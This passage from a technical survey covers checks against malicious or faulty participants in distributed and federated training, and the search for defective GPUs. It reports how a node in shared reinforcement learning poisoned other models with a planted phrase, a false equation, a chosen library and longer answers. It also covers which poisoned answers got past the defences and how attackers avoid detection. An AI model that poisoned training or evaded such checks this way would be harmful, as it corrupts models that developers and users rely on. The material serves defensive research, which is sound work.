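Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted verifiers between the stages. Several workers handle each stage, each with different data, and all their messages pass through a verifier. The verifier doesn't repeat any work. It keeps a running average of the stage's activations, which it updates at each step:

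new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × mean of the workers' latest activations

It keeps a similar average for the gradients that travel back through the pipeline, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

The verifier compares each worker's message with the running average using four measures: the mean absolute difference, the squared distance after putting both on the same scale, the share of entries with opposite signs, and the difference in how their values are distributed along random directions. It raises a flag if any one of these is abnormal. For example, if the average is (2, −1, 3, 1), a worker that sends (2.2, −0.8, 2.9, 1.1) has a mean absolute difference of 0.15 and no reversed signs. A worker that sends (−2, 1, −3, −1) has a mean absolute difference of 3.5, and all its signs are reversed.

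The normal range of distances changes as training progresses, so the verifier derives its thresholds from the last 100 steps. It takes the median of the recent distances and the gap between their 25th and 75th percentiles, and flags any distance more than k times that gap from the median. If the percentiles are 0.12 and 0.18 and the median is 0.15, then with k = 1.5 it flags distances above 0.24 or below 0.06. The lower limit could catch a lazy worker that returns something too close to the average. The verifier adjusts k to keep false flags below a chosen rate, such as 1 percent.

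A verifier that flags a worker notifies the verifiers downstream. They label any anomaly in the same batch "tainted by upstream", don't count it against their own workers and leave the batch out of their statistics. During the backward pass, the verifiers send the affected workers the running average of the gradients instead of the corrupted ones. Training continues, and the attacker sees no change in the system's behaviour.

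A single flag leads to a ban only if the deviation is 100 times the threshold. Each milder violation adds one to the worker's counter, and a worker whose count reaches five is expelled. The counter drops by one after 100 clean steps in a row. This protects honest workers that have an occasional odd batch, but a worker that misbehaves mildly once every 101 steps would never reach five. Such a worker could do little harm with the attacks that the verifier flags, since the verifier replaces the affected gradients.

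### How well SENTINEL works

In the main experiments, 128 workers trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, and a quarter of the workers in each stage were malicious. Without verification, workers that sent zeros instead of activations raised the model's loss (its prediction error) from 3.82 to 11.76. With SENTINEL, the loss stayed at 3.81, and the verifiers banned the attackers after six or seven steps on average. The running average was essential. In a test where attackers sent activations from 100 steps earlier, Dolatabadi and colleagues compared workers only with the current step's mean, and more than three quarters of the accused workers were honest.

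The main measure of success was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accused workers that are guilty) and recall (the share of guilty workers that the verifiers accuse). Dolatabadi and colleagues report scores consistently above 90 percent in their introduction and above 85 percent in their conclusion. Several of their own results are lower:

| Experiment | Precision | Recall | F1 |
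|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, 128 workers, mixed attacks | 84% | 92% | 88% |
| 0.6 billion, 256 workers, noise added to activations | 100% | 26% | 41% |
| 1.2 billion, 64 workers, delayed activations | 38% | 100% | 55% |
| 4 billion, 176 workers, mixed activation attacks | 95% | 69% | 80% |

In the 1.2-billion-parameter test, the verifiers accused five honest workers for every three guilty ones. In other tests, they caught none of the workers that reversed the signs of some or all of their gradients.

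Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks too small to detect are also too small to do much harm. They prove that, under simplified conditions, undetected attacks can move the result away from a proper solution only by an amount proportional to the threshold. The loss in the 4-billion-parameter run was only about 0.05 above that of a clean run. But an undetected attack that reversed 1 percent of the signs in the attackers' gradients raised the loss from 3.82 to 3.99. The model then typically gave the correct next token about 16 percent less probability, a considerable loss of quality.

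The method also needs more trust than an open network provides. The organiser has to run the verifiers and use only honest workers for the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps. Honest workers must also run the first and last stages throughout training. Dolatabadi and colleagues reply that an organiser needs one reliable copy of the pipeline anyway, in case volunteers leave, and that a verifier costs about 15 cents an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker.

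Honest workers must also be a majority in every stage. The experiments ensured this by fixing the number of bad workers in each stage, for example at three of eight. If the organiser assigned the same workers at random, about a third of the stages would have at least four bad ones. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a bound for random assignment, but with 16 stages, eight workers per stage and a 1 percent risk of failure, it guarantees nothing. With 100 workers per stage, it allows 492 bad workers out of 1,600.

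The SENTINEL paper also considers having a second worker repeat everything, as in the copying schemes from 2018 onwards. It estimates that this would catch every attacker but halve the speed of training. SENTINEL is a reasonable choice when the main danger is crude sabotage ruining the run, but it is much less suitable for deciding who deserves to lose a deposit.

### Paying for useful contributions

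An open run can also score participants by whether their work improves the model. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes Gauntlet, a scoring system from the Templar project that rewards participants through a blockchain. A validator applies a participant's update to the model and measures the loss on a small batch of data before and after. If the loss falls from 2.400 to 2.396, the update scores 0.004. Testing every participant on a lot of data would take a lot of computation, so the validator tests only some of them each round and keeps a long-term rating for each, like a chess rating. It also runs quicker checks on everyone to see who is active and has the current version of the model.

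Participants could copy someone else's update instead of training, so each one is assigned its own data. The validator compares how much a participant's update improves the model on a sample of that data and on random data. The improvement should be larger on the assigned data if the participant really trained on it. If it is larger on the random data, the participant gets a negative score.

In an earlier run, participants trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds, each using the 15 best-scoring updates. For about the first half, the model learned faster than in a controlled comparison, which suggests that the rewards encouraged people to process extra data.

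Lidin and colleagues then used Gauntlet to train Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could join, but the organisers expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. That requirement alone makes it expensive for one participant to do the work under many names. At least 70 participants contributed. The system also rescaled updates by their median size so that no single update could dominate the average. The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text.

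The run shows that open participation can produce a good large model. It provides little evidence about how well Gauntlet catches cheats, because Lidin and colleagues don't report how many participants were dishonest or how many of those it excluded. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and the system used updates from 16.9. Some of the unused updates had failed a check, but the organisers also capped the number of contributors at 20 and kept surplus participants to replace any who dropped out. A low score can therefore result from bad luck or slow hardware as well as fraud. An update with a hidden trigger could even score well, since it can improve the model on ordinary text.

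### Poisoned answers in shared reinforcement learning

After this first phase of training, developers often improve a language model with reinforcement learning. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and a simple program gives a reward of 1 to those with the right format and final result. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. If one answer out of four is correct, its advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7. Training then makes every token in that answer more likely. Strangers can easily share this work because they only need to exchange text.

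It is also easy to abuse, as *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) showed. The reward depends on the final result, but training reinforces the whole answer. A malicious node can insert anything into a correct solution, and the honest nodes' models learn it along with the mathematics.

In the main experiments, one of four nodes was malicious and the models had 1.5 billion parameters. After about 40 rounds, almost all the honest models' answers contained the phrase "All hail to the thief". In another test, the models learned to write that 2 + 2 = 5 about 90 percent of the time when a solution called for adding or multiplying those numbers. A third attack made them import a software library of the attacker's choice in over half of their programs, and a fourth more than doubled the length of their answers. The attacks on wording and length worked even if the malicious node didn't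 have the correct results, because it could generate many solutions and use the most common result.

An attacker has more influence when each node answers its own questions, because the attacker then controls every answer in a group. If all of them were correct, none would have an advantage over the others and the models would learn nothing from them. Blagoev and colleagues calculate that the attack works best when half the answers are poisoned but correct and the rest are gibberish.

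They tested two defences, both of which screen individual answers. In the first, honest nodes run each answer through their own copy of the model and reject it if any token is not among the 50 most likely at that point. This works only if all the nodes have the same model. The check stopped the planted phrase and the software library, but not the false equation, probably because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". The long answers also passed. The attacker had asked the model the same question 80 times and submitted the longest correct answer, so every token came from the model.

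The second defence uses another language model as a judge. A judge with 14 billion parameters also stopped the phrase and the library. The false equation spread for about 50 rounds before the models unlearned it, and the long answers again got through. The judge accepted fewer than 4 percent of the poisoned answers containing the phrase or the false equation, but only 75 percent of good, honest answers. A larger judge accepted 96 percent of the honest answers, but also 37 percent of those with the planted phrase. If nodes banned every participant whose answer the judge rejected, they would soon expel most of the honest ones.

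Blagoev and colleagues recommend limiting the length of answers to counter the attack that neither defence stopped. They also propose, but did not test, a stricter check in which any node could regenerate another's answer exactly. This would require all nodes to have the same model, use arithmetic that gives identical bits and publish their random seeds. The check would prevent an attacker from editing an answer or choosing the longest of 80. The reproducible arithmetic would come from work on refereed disputes, in which two parties who disagree about a computation find the first step where their results differ.

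## From 2022: finding malicious participants whose updates are hidden

The checks described so far require someone to see what each participant sent. In federated learning, where participants train a shared model on data they keep to themselves, an update can reveal a lot about that data. Many systems therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the main node only the sum of the updates.

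A common version hides each update behind random numbers that cancel out. Suppose A, B and C have updates of 3, 5 and 4. A and B secretly agree on the number 20, which A adds and B subtracts. A and C do the same with 7, and B and C with 11. The main node receives 30, −4 and −14, which add up to the correct total of 12. (Real systems let the numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock, so that every message looks random.)

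If C submits −400 instead of 4, the total is obviously wrong, but the main node can't identify who submitted the bad value. Secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and can't stop participants from submitting malicious updates (*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, 2026).

### Testing groups instead of individuals

Group testing, which dates from 1943, finds a few defective items among many by testing several at once. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) applies it to secure aggregation. The main node obtains the sum of the updates from each of several small, overlapping groups, tests each sum, and uses the pattern of failed tests to identify which participants are probably malicious.

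For example, six participants could form four groups: ABC, ADE, BDF and CEF. Each participant belongs to a different pair of groups. If ABC and BDF fail while the other groups pass, the passing groups clear everyone except B. But if B and E are both malicious, all four groups fail, as they would if the culprits were A and F, or C and D.

A simple count shows how many tests are necessary. With 15 participants, of whom at most three are malicious, the number of possible sets of culprits is

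1 + 15 + 105 + 455 = 576

for zero, one, two and three culprits. Nine yes-or-no tests have only 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of results, so the main node needs at least ten, even if every test is correct. With up to five culprits there are 4,944 possibilities and the minimum is 13 tests, hardly fewer than testing everyone separately.

FedGT's main design for 15 participants tests eight groups of four. The eight tests can produce only 256 patterns of results, too few to identify three malicious participants every time. Xhemrishi and colleagues' calculations imply that the method misclassifies almost nobody with one malicious participant, about two of the 15 with three, and more than four with five.

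### Noisy tests and the cost in privacy

To test a group, the main node measures how well the group's combined model does on a small set of labelled examples, 100 in the experiments. It sorts the groups into clusters with similar results and similar parameters, passes the best cluster and fails the rest. The tests can be wrong. Suppose that only ABC fails in the example with six participants. A, B and C each belong to another group that passed, so at least one result must be wrong. FedGT compares the probabilities of the possible explanations. If each test has a 5 percent chance of error and each participant has a 10 percent chance of being malicious, the chance that nobody is malicious is about 75 percent.

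Larger groups give more privacy but make malicious participants harder to find. If three of 15 participants are malicious, a random group of four has a 36 percent chance of containing none of them, while a group of eight has only an 8 percent chance. When every group contains a malicious participant, every group fails its test if the tests are accurate, and FedGT flags everyone.

Overlapping groups can also reveal more than their size suggests. In the six-participant example, the main node could add the sums for ABC and ADE and subtract those for BDF and CEF. This leaves twice A's update minus twice F's, so the groups of three give only as much privacy as a group of two. Xhemrishi and colleagues chose their groups of four so that no such combination involves fewer than four participants. This still gives much less privacy than a single sum over all 15 participants.

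### FedGT's results

In the main experiments, malicious participants mislabelled some of their training images. On CIFAR-10 they labelled horses as deer, and on a set of skin images they labelled melanomas as harmless moles. FedGT ran its group tests only once, in the fifth round of training. One version flags everyone whose estimated probability of being malicious passes a threshold. The other estimates the number of culprits and flags that many of the most suspicious participants. With five of 15 participants malicious, the results were:

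| Defence | Horses taken for deer | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Melanomas taken for moles | Accuracy, skin images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 78.1% | 38.7% | 60.3% |
| Robust median, names nobody | 25.2% | 79.7% | 38.5% | 61.7% |
| FedGT, estimated number | 18.6% | 79.5% | 22.7% | 61.4% |
| FedGT, threshold | 5.3% | 76.5% | 17.7% | 54.9% |
| Culprits known in advance | 3.7% | 80.5% | 20.0% | 61.0% |

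The threshold version almost eliminated the attack on CIFAR-10, but it also excluded honest participants, which lowered overall accuracy. On the skin images, it reduced the targeted error more than removing exactly the malicious participants would have, because FedGT also flagged some honest participants whose unusual data biased the model in the same direction. About a fifth of the group tests on these images gave the wrong result. If the errors were independent, all eight tests would be correct less than a fifth of the time.

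Identification helped less against participants who mislabelled everything. With five such participants on CIFAR-10, the robust median, which does not identify malicious participants, reached 78.5 percent accuracy, compared with 76.8 percent for FedGT's threshold version.

A good model doesn't prove that FedGT identified the right participants. In a test with 30 participants, six of them malicious, FedGT used 12 groups of six, and its model performed nearly as well as if exactly the malicious six had been removed. But 12 tests can produce only 4,096 patterns of results, and there are 593,775 possible sets of six, so FedGT can't identify the right six every time. The model can still perform well because excluding a few honest participants does little harm when everyone has similar data.

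The journal version, *FedGT* (2025), adds a comparison with Multi-Krum, a form of Krum that averages several updates, and reports that FedGT did significantly better in several settings. *SMTFL* (2025) tests groups of three and gives all three members the same score, which it acknowledges can penalise honest ones. It then splits up suspicious groups in later rounds. With one culprit among 15 participants and random groups, an honest participant has a one in seven chance of sharing the culprit's group in any round, but only a one in 343 chance of doing so three times in a row. But repeated regrouping shows the main node new combinations of updates, which may gradually weaken privacy.

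### Proving that a hidden update obeys a rule

The main node can also require a zero-knowledge proof that each update satisfies a published rule, such as a limit on its size. The proof reveals nothing else about the update. In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), the participants check each other's proofs.

Each participant first splits its update into shares and gives one to every participant. If at most one participant is malicious, the shares can lie on a straight line. To share the number 7, the sender picks a random slope, say 3, and gives out 10, 13, 16 and 19, the heights of the line at positions 1 to 4. Any two shares determine the line, which has height 7 at position 0, but a single share reveals nothing about the number. If one participant later reports a false share, the main node can correct it, as in the straight-line code described earlier. With up to s malicious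 participants, the shares lie on a curve that s + 1 shares determine, and correcting s false shares takes another 2s. The method therefore works only if fewer than about a third of the participants are malicious.

The sender also distributes shares of a proof that its update satisfies the rule. The others use their shares to compute and publish short summaries, which the main node combines to check the proof. If the proof is invalid, the main node rejects the update and can identify the sender. Finally, the participants add up their shares of the accepted updates, and the main node reconstructs only the total.

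A participant who receives an invalid share can accuse the sender. If more than s participants accuse the same sender, at least one of them is honest, so the sender must be guilty. If s or fewer do, the sender has to publish the disputed shares so that anyone can check them. If the shares are valid, the accusers must use them in their calculations. If not, the main node marks the sender as malicious. Publishing the shares doesn't compromise an honest sender's privacy, because only malicious participants would accuse it, and their s shares aren't enough to reconstruct its update.

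EIFFeL can't falsely accuse an honest participant whose update obeys the rule, but Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that all honest updates do. An honest participant with unusual data may break a strict rule, and the system would then reject their update. It also identifies only some of the culprits. For example, it can correct false summaries without identifying who sent them.

### What a valid proof leaves open

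A harmful update can still satisfy a limit on length. If the limit is 5, the main node rejects (30, 40), which has length 50, but accepts both (3, 4) and (−3, −4), although the second cancels the first. A rule about direction would catch the reversed update, but updates that contain a hidden trigger or the small shifts of *A Little Is Enough* might satisfy both rules. Even a proof that a participant carried out the training step correctly wouldn't help if the participant had trained on mislabelled data.

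The proofs also require a lot of time and communication. With 100 participants, ten of them malicious, and updates of 1,000 numbers, EIFFeL took 2.4 seconds per step. For an image network with 273,000 parameters, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compressed each update to 10,000 numbers, which reduced accuracy by about 7 percent. Each step then took 20.5 seconds and required 132 megabytes of communication per participant. Communication grows in proportion to the length of the update, so an uncompressed update with a billion parameters would require about 13 terabytes per participant.

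EIFFeL at least removes bad updates and continues. RoFL, an earlier system, can check only the size of updates and must abandon the training step if any update fails the check, so a single attacker could stop the training. *Armadillo* (2025), a system that combines secure aggregation with checks on updates, adds that RoFL's claim to protect privacy against a malicious main node has no formal proof.

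Some newer designs apply more elaborate rules. In *ByzSFL* (2025), each participant calculates the weight its own update deserves under an existing defence called FLTrust, and proves that it did so correctly. Participants can do this on unencrypted data, which is much faster than calculating under encryption. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the main node compares each participant's parameters with the sum of everyone's and labels participants below a similarity threshold as malicious. The main node also has to prove that it applied the threshold and added up the rest correctly. This would prevent a dishonest main node from excluding someone arbitrarily, but an honest participant could still fall below the threshold.

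### Tracing an attack after it has succeeded

Some attacks are discovered only when the finished model makes a strange mistake. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces FLForensics, a method that traces one such mistake back to the participants who caused it. FLForensics requires the main node to have stored the shared model and every participant's update at regular intervals, by default every tenth round.

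Suppose the model labels a picture of a car "bird". For each stored round, the main node calculates the gradient of the loss the model would have if "bird" were the right answer. It then gives each participant a score:

score = −(sum over stored rounds of step size × gradient · update)

The dot means multiplying the two lists parameter by parameter and adding the products. For example, with a step size of 1, a gradient of (2, −1) and an update of (−0.5, 0.2), the score is −(−1 − 0.2) = 1.2. A positive score means the participant pushed the model towards "bird".

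An honest participant with many photographs of birds may also score highly, because its updates make "bird" a likelier answer to any picture. The main node therefore calculates a second score in the same way for a random image. These honest participants tend to score highly on both images, while attackers score highly only on the car. FLForensics sorts the participants into clusters and keeps those whose average first score is positive. For each remaining cluster, it divides the second score by the first. It flags a cluster's members as attackers if the cluster's ratio is no higher than the ratio for all the remaining clusters combined.

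Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics with three attacks on five datasets, usually with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. It classified every participant correctly in 11 of the 15 combinations. In the others, it wrongly flagged at most three honest participants and missed at most two malicious ones. Without the second score, it wrongly flagged ten of the 80 honest participants on CIFAR-10 under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. In the same test, FLDetector, which looks for inconsistent updates during training, flagged all 80 honest participants and none of the 20 malicious ones.

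### When tracing names the wrong people

A weakness of the rule for naming clusters is that it names somebody whenever any cluster has a positive first score, because at least one cluster always has a ratio no higher than the combined one. In one test, the trigger was so small that the attack failed almost completely. FLForensics then missed all 20 malicious participants and named ten honest ones. To avoid such cases, the main node can first check whether the two scores differ enough to suggest a deliberate attack. This check correctly classified 96 percent of the mistakes that attackers had planted and 98 percent of ordinary ones.

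Attackers can also reduce their chances of being caught by attacking less often. When each malicious participant attacked in a random fifth of the rounds, FLForensics missed 35 percent of them, but the attack worked on only 20 percent of its targets. Jia and colleagues conclude that attackers must choose between succeeding and avoiding detection. That seems right for the attacks they tested, though an attacker who knew which rounds the main node stored could behave honestly in those and attack in the rest. The method also fails when attackers try to make the model inaccurate in general, because there is no particular mistake to trace back to them.

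Storage is manageable for small models. For CIFAR-10, 150 stored rounds took 15 gigabytes. With ten stored rounds, FLForensics still found every malicious participant, but it also wrongly flagged three honest ones. For a language model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, storing 150 rounds of updates from 100 participants would take 210 terabytes.

A more basic difficulty is that FLForensics needs individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the main node. Jia and colleagues assume the main node can be trusted with these updates, but acknowledge that someone who broke into it after training could read the stored ones. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), which examines attacks on code-completion models, notes that methods for tracing malicious participants in federated learning typically depend on stored gradients. These methods therefore can't be used for code-completion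 models, whose gradients nobody has kept.

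## From 2024: locating defective accelerators by replaying the training job

A company that trains a model on its own machines can load the last saved copy of the model, run the same work again and watch every machine, so it doesn't have to work out from stored updates what each machine did. Rerunning the work ties up expensive hardware, so its value depends on how often machines miscalculate.

### How often silent data corruption occurs

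In 2021, engineers at Google and Meta separately reported that some CPUs in their data centres returned wrong results without any error signal. According to Ma and colleagues, research from this period linked the errors to defects in individual chips. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) lists Alibaba as a third company that has observed the problem at scale.

In 2024, Meta attributed six of the 419 unplanned interruptions in Llama 3's 54-day training run to silent data corruption (SDC), an average of one every nine days on about 16,000 GPUs. Google estimated one SDC event every week or two for its Gemini models.

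*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Numerical errors caused 37 of its interruptions, or 5.5 percent. This category includes NaN errors, which the Llama 3 figures may have counted elsewhere, so the difference in definition could explain part of the increase. Meta traced all 37 interruptions to seven hosts (machines that hold several GPUs), and investigations took from several hours to several days. Removing each host after its first failure would have prevented 30 of the 37 interruptions.

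### What the loss curve conceals

These figures include only the faults that somebody noticed. To study how much can go unnoticed, Ma and colleagues trained models on their fifteen defective nodes. Each defective node trained the same model on the same data as a healthy one, with deterministic software.

When Ma and colleagues trained a model from scratch, every defective node had nearly the same loss as the healthy node, but their parameters differed. One node's parameters matched the healthy node's exactly for 450 steps and then quickly drifted away. Most nodes drifted at similar rates, although some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues infer that the errors only start the divergence, and that ordinary training then widens it. The amount of drift is therefore a poor guide to how defective a node is.

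The different path usually leads to an equally good model. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on several sets of multiple-choice questions. Most defective nodes produced models about as accurate as the healthy node's, and the hardware errors changed no more answers than shuffling the training data differently. But on one node, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning on a reading-comprehension task. The finished model got every question wrong, while the healthy node's model got 91 percent right. The same node produced a normal model on a different set of questions.

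Simulated faults also vary greatly in their effects. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent defects in the circuits of an NVIDIA H100 GPU and inserted the resulting error patterns into 7,664 training runs. The models tolerated rare errors, but errors in some circuits and number formats made training diverge even at moderate rates. The query and key errors that Xia and colleagues found to have lasting effects barely changed the loss at first, so they were hard to detect when they happened.

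Watching the loss is therefore an unreliable way to detect errors. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into training jobs at ByteDance. Watching the loss revealed only 16 percent of the errors, on average 127 steps late.

### Giving every machine the same job

Once engineers suspect a defect, they can run the same small job on every machine and compare the results. Salpekar and colleagues run a deterministic version of the training program on one host at a time, using the same data, and save the model after a fixed number of steps. If one host's saved model differs from the others', that host is probably defective.

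In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring parameters in a two-trillion-parameter model suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers knew which machine held which part of the model, so they could trace the corrupted parameters to their host and confirm the defect with diagnostic tools.

ByteRobust, the ByteDance system that Wan and colleagues describe, uses a similar test when the loss becomes NaN. Every machine loads the same reference model, built like the one being trained, and performs one training step on a fixed input. The system then removes any machine whose output is wrong.

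Tests on single machines are convenient, but a defective chip can pass them because it may fail only on particular data, or only during the pattern of computation and communication that the real job produces. Wan and colleagues report that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool, which also tests machines outside the job, finds about 70 percent of the defects in ByteDance's clusters. ByteRobust therefore replays the job itself when all its other methods have failed.

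### ByteRobust's two groupings

ByteRobust divides the machines into groups, and each group replays a reduced version of the training job on its own. The reduced job has fewer model layers and fewer copies of the model, but it keeps the same tensor and pipeline parallelism, so the machines in a group exchange data much as before. ByteRobust notes which group reproduces the fault, then divides the machines differently and repeats the replay. This is a form of group testing, which FedGT also applies to hidden updates.

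Wan and colleagues give an example with 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. In the first replay, each group is a row of the table below and contains four machines with consecutive numbers. In the second, each group is a column and contains the machines whose numbers leave the same remainder when divided by six.

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
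| Row 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | | |
| Row 1 | 6 | 7 | | | 4 | 5 |
| Row 2 | | | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Row 3 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | | |
| Row 4 | 18 | 19 | | | 16 | 17 |
| Row 5 | | | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |

If machine 13 is defective, row 3 fails in the first replay and column 1 fails in the second, and only machine 13 belongs to both. Larger clusters also need just two replays, because all the groups run at the same time. Two replays are enough as long as no group contains more machines than there are groups. Otherwise, some machines would share both a row and a column, and the replays couldn't distinguish them.

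If two machines are defective, the replay can leave four suspects. For example, if machines 2 and 13 are defective, rows 0 and 3 and columns 1 and 2 fail, and these cross at machines 1, 2, 13 and 14. The same groups would fail if machines 1 and 14 were defective instead. ByteRobust assumes that only one machine is defective, which Wan and colleagues say is typical of SDC incidents. An operator who doubts this assumption could remove all four suspects, but would lose two healthy machines.

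The fault also has to recur in both replays. If it has a 50 percent chance of appearing in each, it will appear in both only a quarter of the time. If it appears in the first but not the second, the operator can only narrow the fault to a row.

In 19 large jobs, each on at least 9,600 GPUs, only 1.23 percent of failures required the two replays. Removing a machine that the automatic checks had flagged resolved 33 percent, and retrying resolved another 23 percent. But NaN errors took the longest to resolve of the eight kinds of incident that Wan and colleagues timed, with an average of 71 minutes and a maximum of two hours.

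### Why ordinary tests miss defective GPUs

Zheng and colleagues studied 23 GPUs with confirmed defects from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before the GPUs entered service caught only a quarter of the defects. Another quarter appeared within two months and a tenth within six months, while 40 percent took about a year. A GPU that has begun to miscalculate usually gets worse. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

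Many defects appeared only in certain kinds of calculation. Zheng and colleagues tested four GPUs that made errors in matrix multiplication, using six number formats. Each GPU failed in at least one format, but all four gave correct results in the two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, so a stress test that used only those two would have missed them. Some GPUs failed only when the inputs lay within a certain range. Error counters, temperatures and clock speeds showed no sign of the defects.

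Synthetic tests, which keep a GPU busy with artificial work such as repeated matrix multiplications, missed more than 60 percent of the defective GPUs. PEPPA-X, a method that searches for inputs likely to expose a fault, found 37.5 percent, and a stress test called GPU-Burn found 20 percent. Standard hardware tools found 30 percent, far below the 70 percent that Wan and colleagues reported for NVIDIA's tool at the same company. The two studies may have used different tools, and they probably counted different defects.

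The symptoms can also look like software bugs. In one case, a GPU miscounted the tokens to send to each part of a model. The program later crashed at a correct line of code because the data didn't fit the space set aside for it. In another case, engineers ran a job ten times from the same saved model. The loss jumped in the first two runs but not in the next two, then jumped in four later runs at different steps. Zheng and colleagues say that engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a bug before they suspect the hardware.

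### Making training repeatable

Zheng and colleagues concluded that the best way to test a suspect GPU is to rerun the job that exposed the problem. Their system, SDCHunter, replays that job with the same model, data and software. Unlike ByteRobust, it doesn't reduce the number of layers, because a smaller model might not trigger the fault.

Comparing the replays works only if healthy machines produce identical bits, but a large cluster has more sources of variation than a single GPU. If a network card fails, for example, the communication software may switch to another way of combining the gradients, which changes the order of addition. In one test, moving a healthy job from 64 to 128 GPUs changed the loss more than a defective GPU did.

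ByteDance therefore fixes the random seeds, the choice of software routines, the order in which parallel threads add numbers and the pattern of communication. It keeps these settings on during all production training, so that a replay repeats what happened when the problem arose. According to Zheng and colleagues, this changed the time per step by less than 0.01 percent and reduced debugging time by 70 percent. These results strongly support deterministic training where one company controls all the hardware and software, although they don't account for the engineering work of rewriting some of the routines.

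### SDCHunter's two-phase search

SDCHunter first looks for the group of machines that contains the defect. Suppose a job trains eight copies of a model, each spread over a pipeline of four stages. SDCHunter splits the copies into two sets of four and gives both sets the same data, so copy 1 should match copy 5, copy 2 copy 6, and so on. Each time a stage passes its output to the next, SDCHunter hashes the output and compares the hash with the one from the matching copy. If copies 2 and 6 agree after stages 1 and 2 but differ after stage 3, one of them has a defective GPU in stage 3. The earliest mismatch matters most, because the error then spreads to the other copies.

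To find out which of the two copies is wrong, SDCHunter runs the same work a third time on spare healthy machines and accepts the majority result. It removes every machine in the faulty copy, and training restarts from the latest verified saved model. This phase replays fewer than 100 steps, and the job resumes within an hour.

The job keeps running while the search for the GPU continues. The removed machines repeat the faulty step alongside a healthy group, and this time SDCHunter hashes every intermediate tensor (an array of numbers that one operation passes to the next). It finds the first tensor that differs and looks up which GPU computed it. That GPU then repeats the same work many times to confirm the defect. This also takes less than an hour.

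The reason for using two phases is the cost of close inspection, which Zheng and colleagues measured at three levels of detail:

| Where the hashes are computed | Extra running time | What a mismatch can locate |
|---|---|---|
| When GPUs communicate | 4.3% | The GPU |
| After every layer | 36.6% | The GPU and, in part, the operation |
| After every operation | 683.9% | The GPU, the operation and the tensor |

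Inspecting every operation would lengthen a one-hour replay to almost eight hours, so SDCHunter inspects them all only on the few machines still under suspicion. Its overhead was below 4 percent on clusters of 128 and 512 GPUs.

A mismatch between two runs can also come from a software bug. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, describes a tool that shows engineers the first point where two runs differ bit for bit. The tool is also in use at ByteDance and has helped diagnose more than twenty production problems, including silent data corruption and timing errors in parallel code.

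By the time its developers submitted their paper, SDCHunter had handled 40 incidents and reduced diagnosis from several days to under an hour. They report that it found all the confirmed defective GPUs, but this is weak evidence because a GPU whose fault nobody could reproduce would probably never have been confirmed. In a more informative test, which used inserted errors, SDCHunter detected 91 percent of the errors, after three steps on average, and always identified the right GPU.

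The method assumes that at least one of the matching copies is healthy. It can identify several defective copies at once, as long as they don't all produce the same wrong result. Independent hardware defects are unlikely to produce identical errors, but colluding attackers could easily do so.

### Faults that rarely recur

A replay can locate a fault only if the fault recurs during the replay. Zheng and colleagues reran the computation that had triggered each alarm and measured how often the GPU gave a wrong result. The error rate ranged from 100 percent to one in 100 million.

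If a fault appears in one training step out of 10,000, a replay of 100 steps has only a 1 percent chance of showing it. Zheng and colleagues estimate that finding a faulty GPU with the usual replay methods takes 2.9 percent as much computation as the whole training run when the fault appears in 1 percent of steps. When it appears in 0.01 percent of steps, they estimate that the search takes almost three times as much computation as the run, so training the model again would take less.

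Rarer faults require much shorter tests. Meta's large job took about 20 seconds per step, so 100 million steps would take more than 60 years. SDCHunter therefore tries to isolate a small piece of the work that still triggers the error and that the GPU can repeat quickly. However, it can do this only when a particular GPU is already suspected.

Detailed monitoring can also hide a fault. When Zheng and colleagues added it to two defective GPUs, the error rates fell, and NaNs appeared that had not occurred in the original run. They attribute this to the monitoring changing the timing of the work inside the chip.

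Ma and colleagues saw a similar effect. One of their nodes rarely made errors when they compared its results after every part of a layer, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they intervened only once per step. Three of the 15 nodes showed no errors under the closer inspection. All 15 showed errors under the lighter one, although that test also used a larger model. They think that frequent comparisons leave the accelerators less busy and so make errors less likely. Light checks are therefore a better way to begin a search, even when there is time for closer ones.

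SDCHunter also starts a replay only after a crash or an unusual loss, so it misses faults that alter the model without causing either. Zheng and colleagues hope to reduce the overhead of hashing enough to run it all the time, and AEGIS, another 2026 system, already checks for defective GPUs during training.

### Slow and stalled machines

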